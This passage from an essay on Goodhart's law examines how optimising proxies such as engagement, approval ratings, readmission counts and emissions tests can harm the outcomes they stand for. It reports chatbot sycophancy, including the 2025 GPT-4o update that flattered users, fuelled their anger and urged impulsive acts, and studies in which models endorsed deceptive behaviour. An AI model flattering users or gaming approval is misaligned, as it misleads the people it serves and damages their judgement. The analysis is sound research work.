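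The table gives an invented example with two posts and two sets of weights. The first set gives 1 point for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for lingering. The second gives 1 point for each.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering | Score with weights 1, 10 and 5 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
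| An insult to the user's political party | 5% | 6% | 8% | 1.05 | 0.19 |

The first set of weights puts the insult at the top because the user is likely to reply to it, perhaps in anger, whereas equal weights put the photo there. The insult can reach the top even if nobody at the company wants users to see insults.

A good argument for ranking by engagement is that people who keep watching cooking videos probably enjoy them, and few could list in advance everything they would like to see. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But alarming posts also draw people's attention, and people scroll too quickly to consider whether they want more of them.

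Milli and colleagues measured how much engagement and preference differ. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts in each of 806 American Twitter users' ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (0.17). They also made readers a little happier (0.12), but increased their anger more (0.27). Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a poor one for the political posts they wanted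 to see.

Platforms could instead rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts this way, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because posts from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a feed based on them could leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. The test had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a company with millions of posts might be able to avoid this.

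### Paying people to leave

People may want to see a post without being better off for having seen it. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) measured well-being more directly by paying people to stop using the platforms. Before the 2020 American presidential election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

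Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. These effects are small, equivalent on average across both platforms to about four people in every hundred saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The gain from leaving Facebook was about a fifth of what psychological treatments typically achieve.

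Some groups may benefit more from leaving. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, and the gains from leaving Facebook were concentrated among people over 35. These comparisons were unplanned, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

Phone records showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, so the experiment did not compare social media with life without it. An earlier experiment by two of the same economists, published in 2020, found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own reports. The 2025 sample was also unusual, since fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the company could not block publication, and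 the outside academics had the final say over the analysis.

Participants also left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, argue that this matters a great deal, because people may use a platform mainly to avoid being left out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student's well-being is 10 if no platform exists. If everyone else joins one, it falls to 6 if the student also joins and 4 if not. The student joins, and engagement rises, but the student is 4 points worse off than without the platform.

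Bursztyn and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would carry out some of the offers with real money.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave while others stayed | $55 | $47 |
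| Payment users wanted to leave when other students were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for all participants on campus, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included in the average | $43 | $9 |

The usual economic measure of a product's benefit uses the first row, and it makes both platforms look valuable. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the result turns negative once they account for the effect on people who stay out. Engagement cannot reveal this loss, since trapped users scroll and click like everyone else. An experiment in which people leave one at a time would also miss much of it.

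The size of the trap is less certain. By the money measure, 60 per cent of TikTok's users would have been better off if everyone on campus left, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. The money measure concerned a month's break on one campus, not the abolition of the app, which may explain some of the gap. College students are also unrepresentative of users in general. Still, only 5 per cent of participants wanted a world without the Maps app, so they were not simply hostile to technology.

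These studies evaluate whole platforms. A chronological feed could also make people afraid of missing out, so the losses cannot all be attributed to optimizing for engagement. To isolate that effect, researchers have to change only the ranking.

### Russell's claim about extremism

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks finds what users like and also learns to change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He said that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO.

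The incentive he describes depends on the period over which the algorithm is trained to maximise clicks. Suppose a moderate user sees 100 posts a week, and clicks on 30 of every 100 moderate posts and 20 of every 100 partisan ones. Software that maximises the next click will always show moderate posts, and will get 300 clicks over ten weeks. But suppose four weeks of partisan posts would turn this user into a partisan who clicks on 50 of every 100 partisan posts. Software trained on the ten-week total does better by showing partisan posts throughout, because it gets 80 clicks in the first four weeks and 300 in the next six, for a total of 380.

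*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in simulations. Software trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and software trained for immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. Penalising the shift reduced it while still producing engagement. But the simulated users followed a mathematical model of how preferences change, and the researchers write that the degree of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

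In an experiment during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Engagement fell, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching off a ranked feed might reveal so little about its effects. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12. For example, 41 per cent of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 per cent of those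 who did not. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists they had found through it.

This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions and that the change can outlast the feed, but not for Russell's mechanism, because users did not become more partisan or more hostile to the other party, and they moved in one direction instead of towards both extremes. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, which could explain the shift even if it made no one more predictable. The feed had no significant effect on well-being in the experiment.

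In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed feeds more selectively. They used a browser extension to move posts hostile to opponents or to democratic norms up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users. After a week, users who saw fewer such posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers say each change is comparable to about three years of the national trend. Political posts drew more engagement than others, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

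*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment, which followed 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. It tested five alternative rankings, most of which favoured posts that might bridge political divides. Together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed need not reduce engagement much. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, and participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effects.

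Results from artificial settings are mixed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied video recommendations for nearly 9,000 people and found little effect on their politics. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Russell's mechanism would take much longer. By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement led people to consume more extreme content than a neutral ranking did.

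The evidence supports a modest version of Russell's claim. Feeds can change political attitudes, usually slightly, and ranking by engagement can favour angry posts. But none of these experiments tested whether users became more predictable, and the simpler explanation is that the software shows people what they already react to. The experiments would also miss slow changes that affect everyone, such as politicians and journalists learning to write angrier posts because those spread further. Larger effects on society therefore remain possible, but these experiments don't support blaming feeds for the resurgence of fascism.

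### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers build chatbots from language models, which learn to predict text. A model trained only to do this may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Helpfulness is hard to define in code, so developers turned to human judgement. In 2017 a team that included Paul Christiano showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the desired behaviour. A program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the score that the robot's software was trained to raise.

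OpenAI later applied this method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the responses of a model trained on human ratings to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Approval worked well as a proxy here, since the models trained on ratings also gave truthful answers more often on a separate test.

The weakness of approval scores is that people like to be agreed with. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or confirm their opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

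In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the model writes responses, and several reward signals rate them for qualities such as correctness and safety. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

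The weight given to each signal matters for chatbots, as it does for social media feeds. Suppose an honest response scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest response scores higher overall (7.4 to 6.6) if the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, but the flattering one does (7.5 to 6.5) if the two signals count equally.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its standard pre-launch tests measured it. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded, so flattery would improve the results of both. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the user data looked good. It later called this decision "the wrong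 call".

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By contrast, Wells Fargo took at least 14 years to abandon its sales goals. It helped that OpenAI could replace the faulty version everywhere at once, and that the flattery was blatant enough for people to notice. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user data looked favourable.

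Milder flattery is harder to detect and may still do harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Many of those models have since been replaced, so the figure may not hold for current ones. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher and were more willing to use it again, so a company that measured only approval would have recorded the harm as an improvement.

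## What separates the cases where targets helped from those where they harmed

Some of the seven cases went well, some went badly, and in others the evidence is mixed. The table gives a short answer to each of the four questions. The company case has two rows because the Indian mills and Wells Fargo had opposite results.

| Case | Did the number move? | Did the underlying outcome move? | What was lost, and how did it come to light? | Who corrected it, and how fast? |
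|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | Yes, waits fell | Probably better, with fewer deaths among emergency patients | Sight of at least 25 eye patients (incident records) and basic care at Stafford (relatives, death statistics) | Regulators, after three to four years at Stafford |
| Drugs | Yes, in all six trials compared | Fewer deaths in three trials, more in three | Patients' lives (randomised trials) | Researchers within two years in CAST, but almost ten years for some cancer drugs |
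| American schools | Yes | Better in mathematics, no clear gain in reading | Education and earnings of the weakest pupils at some Texas schools (records followed to age 25) | Congress, after 13 years |
| Reported crime | Yes | Crime fell, but CompStat's share is unclear | Justice for some victims, and thousands of minor arrests (secret recordings, surveys) | Outside reviewers in New York, nine years after police unions complained |
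| Indian mills | Yes, defects halved | Firms became more productive, but nobody measured workers' welfare | Nothing known | No correction, though half the practices lapsed within nine years |
| Wells Fargo | Yes for individual staff, hardly at all for the bank's average | Worse for customers and staff | Fees, misused personal details and jobs (a newspaper, a city lawsuit) | The bank, after at least 14 years |
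| Chinese grain | Yes, reported harvests soared | Far worse | Millions of lives (later censuses) | The central government, after two to three years |
| Feeds and chatbots | Yes | Slightly worse for Facebook users, mixed for chatbots | Some happiness and calm (experiments) | OpenAI withdrew one flattering model within a week |

The number moved in every row, so an improved number is no evidence on its own that people gained.

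### Five possible explanations

One possible difference is whether the proxy itself affects the outcome or only accompanies it. Manheim argues that rewarding a proxy that only accompanies a goal can damage the goal. In his example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. Pupils then ask questions for the marks, and the class learns less. Extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol seem to have been proxies of this kind. Long waits, LDL cholesterol and HIV in the blood are themselves harmful, and reducing them helped patients.

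China is the main exception. Few things are more closely tied to survival than grain, yet this was the deadliest case, because reported grain had stopped matching real grain. For a proxy to work, the report must match the real quantity, and that quantity must be tied to what people value. American schools are an exception in the other direction. State test scores were a loose and often inflated measure of learning, but Texas pupils whose schools were trying to avoid the lowest rating still earned more as adults.

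These cases can't properly test whether an independent check matters, because researchers could study only cases where someone had measured the outcome separately. But the cases differ in when the check arrived and who could act on it. The researchers running CAST counted deaths while patients were still taking the drugs, and could stop the treatment. The Chinese censuses came decades too late. Wells Fargo's executives could see for years that customers were leaving new accounts empty but kept the sales goals, so it is hard to blame the bank's failure on missing information.

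Severe penalties explain less of the harm from targets than critics tend to assume. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over long waits, and waits fell, while patients waited longer in Wales, where managers had less to fear. Doctors faced no penalty for failing to suppress extra heartbeats, but the drugs they prescribed to suppress them killed patients.

Whether people can reach the target honestly seems to matter more. Most English emergency departments were close to the four-hour threshold in the years Gruber and colleagues studied. Wells Fargo expected half its regions to miss their goals, and no farmer could grow 450 tonnes of rice on a hectare. If honest work cannot reach a target and missing it brings punishment, lying may be the only safe choice. But the federal goal that every American pupil should pass was also impossible, and mathematics scores still rose, perhaps because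 the deadline was 12 years away.

People who are harmed might also protect themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that customers and citizens can put pressure on a failing organisation by leaving or complaining. Chinese villagers could do neither, which helps to explain why false reports led to so many deaths. But emergency patients in England benefited even though they had little choice of hospital. Heart patients were free to stop their tablets but could not tell that the tablets were dangerous, since people who have had a heart attack often die anyway. Social media users can leave, but a student who is the only one to do so may feel left out. The freedom to leave or complain therefore helps only when people can recognise the harm and act without losing too much.

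The last possible explanation, how quickly someone can change the rules, fits only some of the cases. OpenAI limited the damage from its flattering chatbot by reversing course quickly, while Wells Fargo's delay let the damage grow. But the four-hour target helped patients for years with little change, and in China a more responsive rule did harm. Once quotas there followed each year's estimated harvest, false estimates immediately raised what villages owed.

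In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska studied how British governments classified spending between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. They conclude that each new category meant to limit gaming also creates new opportunities for it. When a government promises to protect one kind of spending, for example, departments have a reason to put as much as possible under that label.

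No single explanation fits all the cases. Targets tended to help when people could improve the real quantity, when faking an improvement was difficult, and when that quantity was a cause of the outcome. The ability to complain and the speed of correction seem to have affected the size of a loss more than whether it occurred. This judgement relies on hindsight. Five explanations that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and the table has only eight rows, so another combination might fit equally well.

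### Whether the cases are typical

Reviews that pool many ordinary schemes find much smaller effects than those in the most dramatic of the seven cases. Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found a small average benefit from measuring how well an organisation does and using the results to run it.

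How managers used the numbers mattered more than whether they ran a police force or a hospital. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), Gerrish found that measurement alone typically had a negligible effect, while systems that followed best practices, such as training staff and winning leaders' support, were two to three times as effective as the average. This fits the Indian mills, where managers had recorded defects for years without acting on them. But well-run organisations may be more likely to adopt best practices, and might have improved without them.

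People can also misread accurate figures. The IBM Center describes an experiment in which Martin Baekgaard and Soren Serritzlew gave 1,784 Danes the results of operations at two hospitals. When the labels were "public" and "private", people tended to think the public hospital had more complications, though the figures showed the opposite. They read the same figures correctly when the labels were "A" and "B". An independent check may therefore do little good if its audience already has a strong opinion.

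Evidence for individual bonuses is weaker. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023) pooled 48 estimates from 13 studies of public employees. The average correlation between such pay and good outcomes was positive but below 0.20, which means pay accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The link was weaker for performance than for outcomes such as motivation and job satisfaction. In studies that ran experiments or used more than one source of data, it was trivial and not statistically significant. When all the data come from one questionnaire, a contented employee may rate both the pay scheme and their own work highly, which creates a correlation even if the pay changes nothing.

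*Pay for performance*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 27 studies of six programmes that paid hospitals for results in the United States, England and France. The studies were published up to June 2018. The programmes had at most a small effect on deaths or complications. Penalties seemed to work slightly better than bonuses, and the gains from bonuses did not last. The studies were too dissimilar for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest of its four grades, so the true effects could be quite different.

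*Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* reviewed 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries. It found that payment for results may improve the quality of services but may make little or no difference to people's health. It rated both findings as low certainty, and few of the studies had measured health.

The average target therefore probably does a little good or has little effect. The Chinese famine and the best medical targets are extremes. But an average near zero can hide large gains and losses that cancel out, as it did among the Texas schools trying to earn a higher rating. Pooled results also carry over the flaws of the studies they combine. If a study defines performance as the number that staff are under pressure to raise, successful gaming will count as a benefit.

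### Readmission penalties and deaths from heart failure

None of the studies of American readmission penalties in Cochrane's hospital review reported deaths. Other researchers did count them, and they reached conflicting results.

Since October 2012, Medicare has penalised hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and cost hospitals about $500 million a year, according to Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*. A readmission may mean that the first stay went badly, but it may also be the care a sick person needs.

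The penalty for each extra readmission is much larger than the payment for it. Suppose a hospital treats 200 heart failure patients a year at $10,000 each, and an average hospital would readmit 40 of them. If this hospital readmits 41, it is 2.5 per cent above the expected number and loses about 2.5 per cent of its $2 million heart failure income, or $50,000, which is five times what it was paid for the extra readmission.

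The first alarming result came from a team led by Ankur Gupta, which studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. OR Manager, a trade publication, reported that the share readmitted within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent after the programme began. But the share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent, and the share who died within a year from 31.3 to 36.3.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising before Congress announced the programme in 2010, by 0.27 percentage points between the two earlier periods. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and another 0.52 after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose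 faster than before. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as would be expected if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

The economist Atul Gupta, who is not the Gupta of the heart failure study, reached a more favourable result in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), finding that the penalties reduced readmissions and deaths from heart attacks. In an account of the dispute for Penn LDI, he estimated that heart attack deaths fell by about 1.3 percentage points within a year, and reported no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia.

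He also found that hospitals gamed the target. Better care explained only about half of the fall in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. An earlier version, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), reports that hospitals became much less likely to readmit their own recent patients who came back to the emergency department, and more often kept them "under observation", which did not count as a readmission. They did not treat patients from other hospitals this way, because readmitting those patients brought no penalty.

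### Why the studies disagree

One difference is which deaths the researchers counted. Suppose that 100 people enter hospital, five die there, and eight of the 95 who go home die within a month. The death rate after discharge is 8.4 per cent. If better care keeps two more patients alive long enough to go home, but both die within a month of discharge, then ten of the 97 who go home die. The rate after discharge rises to 10.3 per cent, although the total number of deaths is still 13.

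Wadhera and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting deaths within 45 days of admission, and found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. More recent evidence also suggests that some deaths moved from the hospital to the weeks after discharge. AJMC's *Postdischarge Mortality Remains Unchanged Despite Advances in Heart Failure Care* reports that hospital deaths among heart failure patients fell by 26 per cent between 2008 and 2018, while death rates after discharge have improved little since 2010.

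The comparison group matters more. Ankur Gupta's team and Wadhera and colleagues compared patients before and after the programme began, so anything else that changed in those years could have affected their results. Atul Gupta compared hospitals at high risk of penalties with those at lower risk. He predicted the risk from 2006–07 records, before the law, so that he would not credit the penalty with a hospital's recovery from one bad year.

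In the online appendix, Atul Gupta (2020) repeated the earlier heart failure study on a national sample, changing one feature at a time. The share of patients who died within a year of discharge had risen by 3.1 percentage points. Including deaths in hospital reduced the rise only slightly, to 2.8 points. But the rise was no larger at the hospitals most at risk of penalties, and deaths also rose, though by less, among patients whose conditions the penalties did not cover.

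This suggests that much of the increase had another cause. Healthier people may have moved to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which these studies exclude. Government auditors were also discouraging hospitals from admitting people for short stays. Either change would leave a sicker group of patients in the data even if nobody's care got worse.

Atul Gupta's method could miss deaths caused by the penalties, because every hospital he compared could be penalised. If they had all become equally reluctant to readmit people, the resulting deaths would not appear as a difference between them. When he instead compared the penalised conditions with others, he found a statistically significant increase in heart failure deaths. That comparison could also mislead, because heart failure patients may have been getting sicker faster than other patients.

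His main results also leave open the possibility of many extra deaths. They rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the 30-day death rate for heart failure, even at hospitals certain to face a penalty. But Wadhera and colleagues' data include about 320,000 heart failure stays a year, and the average chance of a penalty was about one in two, so an increase just under that limit could mean about 640 extra deaths a year.

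Later work has not settled the question. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, found rising deaths among white heart failure patients, with no difference in trend for black patients. A study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi, listed in *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, found that heart failure deaths rose during the penalty years. Both studies of deaths describe changes over time, so they share the weakness of the first studies. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, questioned even the benefit, concluding that the penalties had little effect on readmissions.

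The penalties probably did not cause most of the rise in heart failure deaths, but they may have caused some of it. Once nearly every hospital faced the penalties, researchers had no good comparison group. Medicare could have measured their effect by introducing them at randomly chosen hospitals first. *Improving implementation of evidence-based therapies for heart failure* suggests trials of this kind for methods of reducing readmissions.

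### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A better measurement can sometimes settle such a question quickly. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests, partly from how little the steering wheel moved. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

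The cars kept passing their laboratory tests. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road with portable instruments, hoping to show European regulators that diesels could run cleanly. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it.

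California's regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them before admitting the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the excess pollution from the American cars alone would cause about 59 early deaths.

The regulators erred by testing cars in conditions that the software could detect. The engineers measured the same gases on ordinary roads, where the software could not detect a test. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval of new models. But the engineers succeeded because they already knew which gases to look for, and no instrument exists for measuring some other losses.

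### Metrics that change what people value

Nguyen's argument about grades concerns a loss of this kind, which he calls value capture. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* summarises the complaint as metrics distorting the values people start with. In Nguyen's account, people begin with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and come to base their decisions on that version instead. One of his examples is the ranking of American law schools. Applicants once had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become, but many now simply choose the highest-ranked school that will take them.

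Nguyen objects to people adopting an institution's metric as a personal goal, even when they choose it freely. Institutions design metrics to work for everyone, so the metrics have to leave out whatever varies from person to person. Someone who adopts one stops adjusting their values to their own life.

An outcome study could easily record such a loss as a gain. A runner might care equally about scenery, company and speed, and rate her runs 8, 8 and 4 out of ten on these, an average of 6.7. She then buys a watch that measures only speed. A year later she runs alone beside a main road, and the ratings are 3, 3 and 8. By her old standard, the average has fallen to 4.7. But she now cares only about speed, so when a researcher asks how satisfied she is, she answers 8, up from 6.7.

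Researchers can detect part of this by asking people what they care about before and after a metric is introduced. Manheim cites work on "strategy surrogation", in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal. But researchers cannot tell from a survey whether the runner is worse off, because that depends on whether her earlier or later values should count.

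The values a person held before adopting a metric do not automatically deserve priority. Someone who starts counting steps for an insurance discount may discover a love of walking, and few people would call that a loss. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in value capture, when a metric replaces a complex value, but doubts that proxies are bad overall, since people need some way to decide when the real value is too complicated to measure. The possibility of value capture should make us less confident in favourable studies, especially those based on satisfaction. It does not affect a count of deaths, though such a count does not show what people came to value.

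### The long-run rise in life expectancy and income

An optimist might reply that if reliance on statistics were ruining people's lives, the damage should be visible by now. Since 1900, as governments and companies came to rely on statistics, global life expectancy at birth has risen from about 32 years to about 73, and average income has risen several times over.

The rise in life expectancy rules out the most extreme pessimism about targets. Deaths are hard to fake, so life expectancy is a fairly trustworthy measure, and whatever harm targets did to survival was smaller than the gains from everything else. But those gains include clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and better harvests, and we can't compare our world with one that had all of these without the targets. Statistics contributed to some of these gains. In the 1850s, for instance, death records helped the London doctor John Snow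 trace cholera to polluted water. But he used the numbers to find a cause, and nobody was rewarded for lowering them.

It is a mistake to credit targets with a century of progress just because the two happened together. By the same reasoning, we could blame Medicare's readmission penalties, which began in the 2010s, for American life expectancy being almost the same in 2019 as in 2010. But drug overdoses and other causes were killing more people during that decade.

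A long upward trend can also hide a steady loss. A chart of rising incomes, for example, would not show the slight slowing of growth that Terry attributes to earnings targets. Income is itself a proxy, and it leaves out much of what people might lose, such as friendships or satisfying work.

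## What stronger optimization does to a proxy

In the historical cases, people could try only a few ways of raising a number. A hospital manager might test two or three changes to a waiting list in a year, whereas a developer can have an AI system attempt tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever scores best. Researchers have used mathematics and experiments to study how such a strong search for a higher score affects the outcome the score is meant to measure.

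### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world in whatever way raises the proxy.

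Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the model requires the squares of the four amounts to total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table starts from invented figures for a site with plenty of diversity and well-being.

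| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True value rises from 16 to 20, the highest possible, then falls below 16. The proxy rises at every step. In the last step, the proxy gains only 0.14 while true value drops by almost 2.

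Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at the highest possible proxy score, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score better. Workers in the multitask model divert effort in the same way, but they are willing to do some unmeasured work anyway, and the machine is not.

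They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. The first is that changing the world in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or costs more than the one before. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero, so the damage stops at 14.14.

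### Neth's alternative conditions

Neth argues that the first condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Fully optimizing the proxy leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with three units of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with two of each, a total of 4. The condition holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harm from benefit.

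The condition is too strong. It never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy could still do harm in that case.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than when they started. The person with three units of each meets this condition, but the person with two of each does not. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible world contain more than the minimum of some omitted attribute. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy cannot produce the best outcome, but the result may still be better than the present.

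The Actual Balance condition is easy to satisfy. For example, a hospital that eliminated waits by ending all care would be worse than almost any real hospital. But the English waiting-time targets could satisfy the condition and still help patients for years, because nobody pursued them to that extreme. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and cannot be used to predict when a proxy will start to do harm.

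A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a machine whose values match people's in all but a few situations. In their example, it controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth at 0 because it makes two trains crash. The machine agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.

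How much this matters depends on how strongly the machine optimizes. In one formula that Cross and colleagues use, the machine is more likely to pick settings it scores higher, and a number for the strength of optimization controls how much more likely. At zero strength, the machine picks a setting at random and the chance of a crash is 25 per cent. That chance rises to 31 per cent at a strength of 1, 70 per cent at 10, and 99 per cent at 50.

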